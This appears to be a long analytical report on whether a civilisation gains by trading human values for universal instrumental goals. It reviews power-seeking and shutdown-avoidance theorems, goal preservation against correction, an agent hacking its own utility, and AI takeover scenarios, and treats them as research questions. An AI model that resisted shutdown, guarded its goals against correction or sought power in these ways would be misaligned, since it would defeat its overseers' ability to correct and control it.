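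Absolute convergence follows when the larger range of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. An agent can then start from its favourite lottery in the smaller range and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another can gain this way, so every such agent would run at least a small risk to reach the better position.

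Relabelling weakens the result because an extra option may attract only agents who would have gone the same way without it. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more choice, but both its lotteries move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. Agents therefore go up if they prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if they prefer outcome 2, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

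Several items on the usual list of universal means fit this scheme, with some idealisation. A dead agent has only one lottery left. If it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it every option that death would, and usually more. An agent that acquires free information can always ignore it, so the information never narrows its range of options. Money and energy widen that range in every direction, if they help with any aim whatever. Tarsney accepts that real choices seldom fit these patterns neatly, because nearly every action rules out some option that another action would have left open.

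### Why power cannot rank every option

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power, and therefore no single numerical scale, can replace these partial comparisons. His example has ten possible outcomes and two positions that give different kinds of control. In the veto position, the agent can rule out one outcome, after which the other nine are equally likely. In the boost position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

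An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest a utility of 1. It expects a utility of 1 with the veto, because it can remove the bad outcome, and 11/12 with the boost. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest a utility of 0. It expects 1/9 with the veto and 1/4 with the boost. Whether most agents prefer the veto or the boost therefore depends on whether most are easy or hard to please, which symmetry and regularity do not determine.

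This affects the argument under *Value is Fragile*, where the defender of universal instrumental values spoke of civilisations deviating from them to different degrees, which requires a scale. We can rank plans by a civilisation's chance of lasting a billion years, but that ranking reflects a particular goal, and agents with other goals may have good reason to rank the same plans differently. For example, a civilisation that most fears one specific catastrophe should want the veto and one that hopes for a rare but excellent outcome should want the boost, yet neither is closer to the universal values.

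The theorems predict more about agents near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any agent, whether easy or hard to please, because absolute power lets it have its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an AI has a good chance of controlling everything, we can therefore expect it to be tempted, unless it already has excellent prospects or the attempt would require great sacrifices. The theorems predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people control little and must accept risk and the loss of a quiet life. So they give the clearest forecast for an agent that is about to have no rivals, whereas the case for giving up human values assumes that rivals will continue to exist.

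The theorems also do not settle whether one agent's power limits another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once they disagree and stop deferring, one person's power does limit another's, which was Shulman's point against Roko. Tarsney leaves for later work the question of exactly when an agent benefits from disempowering others.

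All of this is about agents that maximise expected utility. Clark notes that such arguments don't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good. Many people would say this describes them when they choose between a career in medicine and one in music. Clark also notes that a leading proposal for AI systems that accept shutdown relies on incomplete preferences.

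### From useful to catastrophic

In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad doubts that any of this supports the claim that AI will seek to disempower humanity. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that certain things would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents would pursue those things. The third is that many agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

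He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The most basic is that it concerns the wrong claim. It implies that agents have a reason to avoid shutdown. That would help explain why nobody could stop an AI that was already determined to take over, but it does not show that AIs would be determined to do so.

Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of every future in the two rooms, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Perhaps most agents would enter, in which case engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. Or perhaps a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, in which case the number of states was never much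 evidence about shutdown either. The same problem arose with the blue house and the green house, and it seems to me a serious one for any argument that rests on counting alone.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent with particular values by shuffling those values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he places on those two acts were swapped, he would rob her, and the same swap could be made with many other crimes. But it is not luck that he isn't a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity to learn did not pick his values at random. Developers do not pick an AI's values at random either, even though training is imperfect.

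The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoids this objection because it concerns one agent and compares how much that agent cares about a region with how much it could gain elsewhere. But applying the theorem to humanity requires the premise that the agent cares too little about people, and Thorstad finds the evidence for that premise weak. Tarsney would partly agree, since he does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He does say that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair point about caution, though his theorems do not establish that probability.

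### Survival has weaker support than keeping one's values

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what to expect of an agent whose desires were chosen at random. Clark reports that Gallow found biases rather than guarantees. Such an agent leans towards preserving its desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on", but Gallow puts the odds that it will promote its own survival at no better than even.

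This appears to contradict Tarsney, who found some support for survival. Tarsney's assumption that an agent can stay alive, do nothing, and still get whatever its death would bring about may partly explain the difference. That assumption is often false. For example, a man whose life insurance would clear his family's debts can't clear them by sitting at home. When death would make something possible that life does not, surviving means giving up some options to keep others, and an agent with unknown desires might prefer either set.

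Clark has a reply that does not involve random desires. If a goal requires the agent to keep working, then being shut down early sets the goal back, whatever other agents may want. Most of what people value requires this kind of continued work, but the reason to survive comes from those values, so a civilisation that had dropped them would not automatically have it.

An agent's survival may depend on preserving its goals. Omohundro observes that an agent with many copies could tolerate losing one, yet each copy will usually want to preserve itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Bostrom suggests that for software agents, keeping the same goals might even be a key part of what survival means, in which case an agent that gives up its final values to survive has not fully survived.

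### When an agent should keep its goals

Omohundro's chess robot resists having its goal changed to checkers because it judges the change by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this reasoning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In one of their models, the agent chooses at every step both its action and its utility function for the next step. They concluded that this kind of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its present utility function. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can permanently set its own utility to the maximum. If the program judges the future by the function it will have then, it makes the change and afterwards only has to stop anyone from reversing it. A program that uses its present function leaves the bug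 alone because it foresees no chess victories after the change.

Everitt and colleagues mention a worry that an intelligent agent might exchange its goal for a trivially easy one and then strive only to survive. A civilisation that gave up human values because survival is easier to achieve would be making this mistake. The break-even rule avoids this mistake by measuring overlap by people's current values.

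As Bostrom's list implied, a civilisation that gives up its final values in order to survive breaks one universal rule, goal preservation, to follow another, survival. That is awkward for anyone who, like Roko, would adopt the rules because they are universal, and on Gallow's analysis the broken rule has the better support. Goal preservation counts against the exchange when the civilisation decides whether to make it, even if the rule would be broken only once because a pure expander would afterwards guard its new value as carefully as anyone. Making goal preservation an end in itself doesn't help either, because it would either protect the human values the civilisation already has or, if it covered only the new values, give no reason to adopt them. Someone who makes the exchange because the overlap exceeds *k* / *d* avoids this inconsistency, since the exchange then serves the civilisation's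 present values.

### The exceptions

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, lists three circumstances in which a system has reason to change its utility function. One is that the function refers to itself. For example, an agent whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function equals zero does best by setting that function to zero. Omohundro calls this very obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such an agent. Bostrom mentions a milder human case, in which people decide to have a child knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. Some of them may want to become the kind of person who loves a child.

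Another exception arises "when the storage required to represent the utility function is significant". Omohundro thinks this case is unlikely, but says the system might then delete parts of the function that it believes it will not use. For example, a civilisation with no horses and no prospect of any could forget its views on how to treat them. But a civilisation that plans a late switch intends to use its human values, so the exception gives it no reason to delete them.

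Bostrom's looser version of this exception requires only that the values be unlikely to affect a decision, but a careful agent would also consider how large the effect might be. If storing the values takes 1 unit of resources, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they will determine how a million units are used, keeping them is worth 1,000 units on average. Values that go unused for a billion years and then determine what to do with a galaxy would be well worth keeping, unless storing them took a vast amount of resources.

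Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the exception he found most interesting, which involves other agents. A system might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off, and then reveal the change to an opponent. An opponent who believes the change is real may decide not to attack.

The three exceptions do not contradict the result of Everitt and colleagues, whose assumptions rule them out. In their model, utility does not depend on which utility function the agent has, and the agent's surroundings do not respond when it changes the function. The agent therefore cannot free resources by deleting a value or deter anyone by adding one. These assumptions are reasonable for a program working alone on a task, but much less so for a civilisation whose rivals can observe it.

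Miller and colleagues argue that an AI far stronger than everyone else has no need to change its goals to suit others, and that one with a few powerful peers will probably change them somewhat. They argue that an AI among many equals, where doing slightly worse than the rest means elimination, will abandon almost all of its original utility function for one that makes others treat it well. This is an informal argument rather than a theorem, but it identifies a way for goal preservation to fail gradually. Suppose an agent gives up a tenth of the remaining weight on its original goal at each of 20 steps. It ends with about 12% of the original weight, and it judges each change after the first by values that earlier changes have already diluted. An agent that foresaw the whole series could judge it by its original goal, but would still accept keeping only 12% if refusing meant certain elimination.

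## Comparison: how far human values already overlap with these means

An agent that gives up most of its original goal under pressure loses little if its new goal happens to achieve most of what the old one aimed at. In the comments under *Value is Fragile*, the defender of universal instrumental values believed that humans are in roughly this position because natural selection shaped their values. The opponent partly agreed, on the grounds that people admire great achievements for their own sake and settling the universe quickly would be one.

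But the desires that selection produces need not match what it selects for. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate as much sperm as he could, but most men don't do this. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. We therefore can't tell from the origin of human values how close they are to the universal means now.

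### What people say they value

Psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a questionnaire in which people rate values such as wealth, honesty or an exciting life as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Bardi grouped 45 of these values into ten types. They compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations with about 14,000 teachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. The table gives the averages for the 13 national samples. The last column, added for this report, sorts the types by the universal means that each most plainly serves.

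| Type of value | What it covers | Average rating | Nearest universal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Honesty, loyalty and help towards people one knows | 4.72 | Cooperation |
| Self-direction | Creativity, curiosity, choosing one's own goals | 4.42 | Knowledge and technology |
| Universalism | Justice, peace, beauty, care for strangers and nature | 4.42 | Mostly none |
| Security | Safety of family and nation, social order | 4.38 | Survival |
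| Conformity | Politeness, obedience, self-discipline | 4.19 | Cooperation |
| Achievement | Success, ambition, influence | 3.85 | Resources |
| Hedonism | Pleasure, enjoying life | 3.73 | None |
| Stimulation | Daring, variety, excitement | 3.08 | None |
| Tradition | Humility, devotion, respect for custom | 2.85 | Cooperation |
| Power | Wealth, authority, status | 2.35 | Resources |

Suppose each rating is a weight, so that a type rated 4 counts twice as much as a type rated 2. Security, achievement and power then make up about 28% of what people value. Adding everything that serves cooperation or discovery raises the figure to about 70%. By the break-even rule, giving up the other 30% would be justified only if keeping it cut the chance of survival by more than 30%, for example from 0.90 to below 0.63. These figures are very rough, because Schwartz and Bardi shifted every sample to the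 same average to remove national differences in how people use the scale. The ratings are therefore better for ranking the types than for adding them up.

The ranking was similar nearly everywhere. In 83% of the samples, the ratings had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the worldwide average, where 1 is perfect agreement. Power, which includes wealth and so comes closest to resource acquisition, ranked last on average in all three sets. Even American students, who rated achievement and pleasure unusually high, ranked it last.

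That ranking looks bad for the overlap claim, but Schwartz and Bardi explain it in a way that partly supports the claim. They suggest that a group needs three things from its members to survive and prosper. Most importantly, members must get along with the people closest to them. They must also be willing to work and think of new solutions, and they must be able to satisfy some of their own desires, or they will stop contributing. Benevolence serves the first need, and self-direction serves the other two without threatening anyone, while the pursuit of power often harms other members. If this explanation is right, a group survives better when its members care more about each other than about power, so the defender can count human kindness as a means of survival.

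Schwartz and Bardi's explanation, which they call tentative, implies that the ranking depends on how people live. In all the black African samples, conformity came first and self-direction was unusually low. Schwartz and Bardi suspect this is because households were large, averaging more than ten people, and living together in them requires obedience and leaves little privacy. If household size can change which value comes first, a population that lives on other planets or runs as software might well rank values very differently.

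*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025) used a later version of the questionnaire, which divides the ten types into 19 narrower values. The security of society came first, which is unusual. Stimulation came near the bottom, as it does elsewhere. Power over people and power over resources, which this version rates separately, were also near the bottom, so people's low opinion of power is not only a dislike of controlling others.

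People might claim values on a questionnaire that they don't act on. Schwartz and Bardi respond that people's ratings match their behaviour in the expected ways, including how they vote, which jobs they choose and whether they cooperate. A more serious problem is that the questionnaire doesn't separate means from ends. A father who gives family security a 7 may want safety for its own sake, or so that his children can grow up and enjoy their lives.

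The ratings also don't measure what people would give up. Someone with a working tap seldom thinks about water, and someone whose life has plenty of variety may rate variety low but still be unwilling to live without it. The questionnaire includes no question about consciousness, which every respondent has.

### Losing a single component

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gives three examples of how losing one value could make the future almost worthless. A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants all the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no inner experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the third mind is possible.

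If he is right, adding up ratings is a mistake. Suppose a future has ten equal components of value, and a civilisation keeps nine in full and loses the tenth. If the worth of the future is the sum of its components, 90% remains, but if it is their product, nothing does. Keeping 90% of every component would leave only about 35% of the product. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) also treats value as a product of factors when he argues in *Better Futures* that an ideal future, which he calls "eutopia", is fragile.

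Multiplying values together, so that losing any one makes the total zero, is too strict for most human values. A world without sugar would be slightly worse than this one, not worthless. Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one value whose loss would be fatal. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he considers most important. Losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value, but if aliens had evolved just these few, people might want to be friends with them. A high overlap would therefore require only a few shared values, but all of them would be necessary. Sympathy resembles benevolence, the highest-rated type in the surveys, while boredom, as a desire for variety, belongs to stimulation, one of the lowest.

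Several commenters replied that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would have it. An agent that never tries anything new gets stuck with poor methods. Yudkowsky agrees that agents need to explore, but thinks that most would explore only as much as is efficient. In a town with 100 restaurants whose food never changes, an efficient diner with 10,000 evenings to fill would try each restaurant once and then eat at the best one for the remaining 9,900. Most people would be very tired of that restaurant within a month.

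One commenter looked for evidence in animals. Parrots, dogs and cats suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. The animals that get bored tend to have large brains, long lives and changing surroundings, so they have more to gain from learning. The commenter concluded that continued competition would keep changing the environment, which would keep minds curious. He judged boredom mostly by how much an animal moves, which is a crude test, but his conclusion is reasonable for minds that have rivals. Those minds would be curious only about what might be useful, though, whereas people read novels about things they will never need to know.

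Another commenter asked how a paperclip maximiser could be dull if it mastered fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets. A human observer might well find it fascinating, but the maximiser would have no observers. Once it had the best technology, it would spend the remaining billions of years making paperclips.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave rough odds that other minds would share three human traits. For an evolved alien species, he rated the chance of something like pleasure and pain as high, because natural selection can easily produce learning by reward. He rated the chance of humanlike boredom as medium and of a sense of humour as low. For a paperclip maximiser that people had built by mistake, or that had arisen from self-improving code, he rated pleasure and pain as medium and the other two as low. One reader asked what humour had to do with whether a civilisation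 succeeds. It probably has very little to do with it, so a civilisation that valued only success might have no sense of humour.

### Replies from Hanson and Wei Dai

The economist Robin Hanson commented on the essay that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's arguments and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate because people judge it by the values it gave them.

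Hanson (2025) objects more fully in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI. He argues that their reasoning proves too much, because if training makes an AI's eventual desires unpredictable and almost certainly joyless, natural selection and cultural change should do the same to the desires of human descendants. He doubts that joy is rare, that past selection tells us nothing about what a creature will want later, and that all influence over descendants has to come at the start.

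Readers of Hanson's review disagreed about how predictable desires are. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable because evolution gave animals simple detectors for useful things such as rich food, and new foods that resemble the old ones set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism in this way. His examples bear more directly on overlap, because they are the sort of thing people would miss in a civilisation devoted to growth.

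Hanson is right that change alone does not destroy value. A villager from 1500 would dislike much of modern life but would still recognise weddings, songs and quarrels between neighbours. However, each generation since has inherited a human brain and most of its parents' culture, so it began with nearly every component of human value in place. Adopting the universal means as ends would drop many of those components at once, the kind of change *Value is Fragile* describes, so Hanson's objection is more persuasive about slow drift than about adopting these means as ends.

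Wei Dai, another participant, sorted human values by the conditions that are likely to produce them.

| Values | Who is likely to have them |
|---|---|
| Power, resources | All intelligent beings |
| Boredom, knowledge | Creatures with roughly human brainpower |
| Reproduction, survival, family and tribe | All creatures under evolutionary competition |
| Individual identity, fear of death | Competing creatures that can't copy their minds |
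| Pleasure, pain | Competing creatures that can't stimulate their own reward systems directly |
| Beauty, status, sex | Creatures that reproduce sexually |
| Music, art, literature, humour | Intelligent creatures that reproduce sexually |
| Honesty, reputation, piety | Intelligent creatures that can't directly prove what they believe |

Dai attributed a taste for salt to the particular environment humans evolved in, and a love of Mozart to chance and cultural drift. He thought that if a single AI quickly took control of everything, the only values to survive without special effort would be power and resources, but that many others might last in other futures. Someone replied that the number of surviving values doesn't matter if a critical one disappears. The objection is fair, but Dai's list still shows how the overlap depends on circumstances. Technology could remove many of the conditions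 in the right-hand column. A mind that can copy itself has less reason to fear death and no need to attract a mate, and one that can open its memory for inspection doesn't need a reputation for honesty.

### Play, art and consciousness under harder competition

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes a future in which several of these conditions disappear together. His main example is uploads, human minds that run as software. An upload can copy itself almost instantly and the copy is already an adult, so the population could double in days. Economic growth could not keep up, and average income would fall to near subsistence. Uploads that spent resources only on earning and copying would then outcompete the others.

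In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, the most successful uploads do drab, repetitive work without a break. They have no time for jokes, dancing, philosophy or friends. Humans enjoy these things because an inclination toward them helped their ancestors, but it might not help an upload.

Behaviour that seems useless has often turned out to be useful, which gives some hope. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can bear, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of good genes. Art, jokes and parties may similarly signal a person's wit, wealth or friends. If future minds also need to show off, they might keep some of these activities.

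Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many natural displays serve to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. Second, there may be easier ways to prove the same qualities. A bank deciding on a loan looks at the applicant's financial statements rather than her watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need displays such as poems. Third, some displays are worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. Easy inspection seems the most worrying of the three, because it would also remove Dai's condition for honesty and reputation.

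In Bostrom's other scenario, consciousness disappears. Uploads hire specialized modules, one after another, to do their accounts, put their thoughts into words and manage their lives. Uploads that keep doing these tasks themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be an intricate and very productive economy in which nobody is conscious. The modules might still help each other, follow rules and make discoveries, so an outside observer could conclude that benevolence, conformity and self-direction were thriving. The scenario requires that a humanlike bundle of abilities not remain the most efficient design. Bostrom accepts that it might, but sees no good reason to be confident that it will.

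He doesn't predict either scenario, and he thinks there is no strong reason to assume that competition will or won't run this way. He is arguing against the belief that we can trust evolution to lead somewhere good. He adds that the loss could be enormous even if people with human tastes survived in their present numbers, because others might take nearly all the remaining resources in the universe.

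His remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives. A smaller power that tried this alone would reduce its output and fall behind its rivals.

### Millidge's case for competition

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He argued that fierce competition produced human values, so a theory in which it destroys all values must be wrong somewhere.

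He begins with plankton. They compete for sunlight in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single best kind has replaced all the others, and he gives four reasons why. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns. An organism has limited energy, so it has to specialise. Each species also creates openings for others. And when a species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to counter it, which reduces its advantage (frequency-dependent selection).

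These mechanisms explain diversity but not values, since plankton presumably don't value anything. To explain values, Millidge turns to animals that live together. A group can usually defeat an individual, so selection favours affection and friendship, which hold groups together. Anger leads animals to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Play and curiosity get them to explore. Human cultures then develop these drives into general ideas, such as duty, honour and justice, and teach them to the next generation. Millidge expects societies of AI systems to need cooperation too, and thinks they might invent some of the same ideas.

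He names six conditions for this to happen and considers whether AI systems would meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What might change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The others can join together to restrain any one agent | One system might become stronger than all the rest combined |
| Gains from trade | Agents cooperate when both sides benefit | Systems with a single, fixed goal might have little to offer each other |
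| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to discourage it | Systems might read each other's thoughts, which would make cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Agents that will meet again have reason to behave well | AI systems might remember for longer than people do |
| Good communication | Agents need to negotiate | AI systems might exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save working out every case | Systems might calculate each time whether stealing pays |

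The changes to memory and communication would probably make cooperation easier, so AI systems might cooperate better than people do. But more cooperation doesn't always make values more human. Millidge expects that if cheating became impossible, many of the values that now discourage it would disappear, though he thinks this might be good. AI systems might also merge instead of trading, in which case theories about separate agents would no longer apply.

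One reader of the talk objected that evolution could have given tool-using social animals instincts as different from human ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another noted that the cooperation might not include human beings. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but this reader did not value them in themselves and thought that a world with only corporations would be dead. A commenter, apparently Millidge, replied that competition does not always produce goodness, though it had done so in human evolution. He accepted that future cooperation might leave humans out and might not resemble the values people consider good.

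The most damaging objection is that cooperating with someone for your own benefit is different from caring about them. Suppose a settlement earns 5 units a year by trading with a weaker neighbour, but could seize the neighbour's stores, worth 60 units, and end the trade. If it values only its own growth, it has good reason to keep trading when 20 years of trade lie ahead, worth 100 units, but it seizes the stores when only 10 years remain, worth 50. A settlement that gives its neighbour's loss the same weight as its own gain keeps trading in both cases, because the seizure has no net benefit. Competition can favour the cooperation that both settlements show while trade is worth more than the stores, but only the second settlement has the concern for others that people rate so highly in the surveys.

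## Cost estimates: what keeping human values costs a growing civilisation

A settlement that spares a weaker neighbour out of concern, when it would gain more by seizing the neighbour's stores, ends up poorer than a settlement without that concern. In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, Tyler considers such losses a danger to a whole civilisation. Many people want advanced AI to obey or protect humans, and he expects this dependence to become a handicap. He illustrates this with a scene from *Superman II* in which an alien villain notices that Superman cares about humans and uses that concern to attack him.

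Tyler also has a more practical worry, that machines that insist on keeping humans around will tend to stay on Earth, exposed to large meteorite strikes, because humans travel badly in space. He accepts that one dominant system could remain stable with almost any goal, and that a meeting with aliens is unlikely any time soon. If they do meet, he expects one civilisation to drive out the other, and the one that cares about more than expansion to lose. He gives no figure for how much growth or safety an agent gives up by keeping such values.

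The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, removes part of the worry by distinguishing labour from the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Similarly, humans could be useless as space travellers while their values directed machines that travel well. Superman's weakness, that a rival can threaten what he cares about, is harder to remove because it applies to any agent that cares about something. Even a pure expander has this weakness, since a rival can threaten its growth.

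Keeping humans alive would take few resources. A person needs about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* identifies delay as the main drawback for an AI. Keeping people alive would probably slow its industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually use by well under a billionth.

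*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that an AI would give up even this small amount of power only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with that power. Similarly, few people set out sugar for the nearest anthill. This is a good reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would spare humans, but a civilisation that does care about them would find the amount very small.

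### Shulman's two civilisations

Carl Shulman made numerical estimates for the wider question in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts are pure expanders. Shulman argued that the Locusts would have almost no advantage, because the Eudaimonians can use the late switch, expanding at close to top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can.

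Both civilisations would probably send self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves at each star and launch them towards the next. Each probe needs an AI to run it, star charts and a huge library of technical knowledge. The Eudaimonians' probes would also carry an instruction to turn eventually to welfare, which could describe what to build or tell the probe to obey orders sent after it. Shulman suggested that this might add one part in a billion to the data. Most of a probe's mass would be engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment, so the extra data might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be less than four light days behind. A meteorite impact or an awkward gap between stars would make a bigger difference.

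Shulman's figures are illustrative, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the slowdown were a million times greater, the Eudaimonians would end up 10,000 light years behind, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

The smaller handicap, one part in a trillion, would not matter, because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to catch, so settlers can reach only those within some billions of light years. Over that distance, the slower probes would fall behind by only a small fraction of a light year. In an endless universe that was not expanding, they would lag by a trillion light years after a trillion trillion, and the faster probes would surround them and take nearly everything beyond.

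The break-even rule compares the share of the reachable universe that a civilisation would win with its human values to the share it would win without them. If Shulman is right, dropping human values would be worthwhile only if their overlap with universal instrumental values were complete to within one part in a trillion.

Hanson agreed with Shulman, provided that the Eudaimonians competed as aggressively as everyone else at first and used each star system for happy lives only once it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the competition there. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The plan is also more bearable than it sounds, because the switch would happen one system at a time, and stars near home could support happy lives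 long before the frontier reached its limit.

### Patience and who has it

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in 2013 about competition in general. He argued that selection favours the patient, not the selfish as people often assume. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and stop others from taking everything first. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will therefore compete as hard as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves.

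This is not how evolution has usually worked, and Christiano gave two reasons. Animals don't plan towards distant goals, so they spread only if more immediate desires lead them to multiply and take territory. Humans do plan, but they can't copy their values reliably. Their children form their own values, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's. Machines that planned far ahead and copied themselves exactly would avoid both problems.

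Patience can make an agent much richer. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. One spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other 3%, so their wealth grows at 4% and 2%. With continuous compounding, the first is 7.4 times as rich as the second after 100 years, whether it is saving for concert halls or for more factories. (These figures, and those in the growth example further on, are this report's own calculations, not estimates by any of these writers.)

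Equal returns are a strong assumption. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, points out that some people invest in Google and others in Pets.com, a company that failed. Christiano had accepted a similar point but answered that luck changes who wins without changing each investor's expected return. But some losses aren't due to luck. Tomasik notes that countries may join forces against one that looks likely to dominate, and that majorities take some wealth from the rich. A group that announced a plan to save for centuries and then take charge would be an obvious target.

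Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, has a different complaint, which is that patient people may want terrible things. He models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is a group's share of the population, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and *f̄* is the population's average rate. A group's share grows if it spreads faster than average. Suppose that people with humane values who care about the long run start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 per year, while everyone else cares only about the near term and spreads at a rate of 1 per year. The humane group then reaches 10% within 5 years and 60% within 10.

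Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care intensely about the future. They start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8. The humane group now rises to just over 20% and then declines, and the equation gives it about 1% by the twentieth year. But this result depends on the fanatics keeping up their pace. In another of his examples, several fanatical movements take turns spreading very fast and lose ground in between, and a humane group that grows steadily can eventually outnumber them.

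He says nobody should be confident that fanatics will lose, though he doesn't predict that they will win. Humane people may cooperate better and see the world more accurately. But they are slower to do anything drastic, because they know how much is at stake and that they could be wrong about the facts or about morality. Someone with purely short-term aims may act sooner and still shape the distant future, for instance by taking a country out of a climate treaty.

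This hesitation is a disadvantage of human values that Shulman's extra file doesn't account for. Crawford's fanatics are also a problem for Christiano's argument. A pure expander is as patient as an agent can be, because it uses its resources only for growth. Selection for patience would help a civilisation with human values outlast those that consume their resources quickly, but it would help a pure expander at least as much.

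### Costs that compound

Redwood Research's month of delay sets an expanding civilisation back only once, while hesitating before bold steps sets it back each time. Suppose a rival grows at 2% a year. One civilisation gives up 1% of its resources at the start and then grows at the same rate as the rival. Another gives up nothing at the start, but its values lower its growth rate from 2% to 1.98%.

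| Years | Size relative to the rival after a one-off loss of 1% | Size relative to the rival with growth of 1.98% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 81.9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 13.5% |

The second civilisation looks almost unharmed after a century, but it ends up less than a seventh the size of its rival. So a small loss in any one year is reassuring only if we know it doesn't compound.

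No economy could grow at 2% a year for 10,000 years, because it would multiply by about 10^86, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Once a civilisation has the best possible technology and has used up nearby resources, it can grow only by reaching new stars, and it can't travel faster than light. Compounding losses are therefore most dangerous early on, while economies and technologies still multiply. Shulman's figures describe a later stage, when probes already travel at close to the physical limits, so they are weak evidence about the centuries before that, when one civilisation might get so far ahead that the others never launch a probe.

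### When would it be safe to switch?

Tyler said in the discussion of Shulman's argument that it was bizarre to try to dictate a change of values to beings billions of years in the future. He thought these descendants would know what they wanted better than people today do. He also warned against too much "happiness juice" before a civilisation had settled basic questions of security, which he didn't expect for the next billion years or so. In his view, the danger from unknown aliens never clearly ends. According to another comment defending universal instrumental values, fear of aliens would push a civilisation in the same direction even if no aliens existed.

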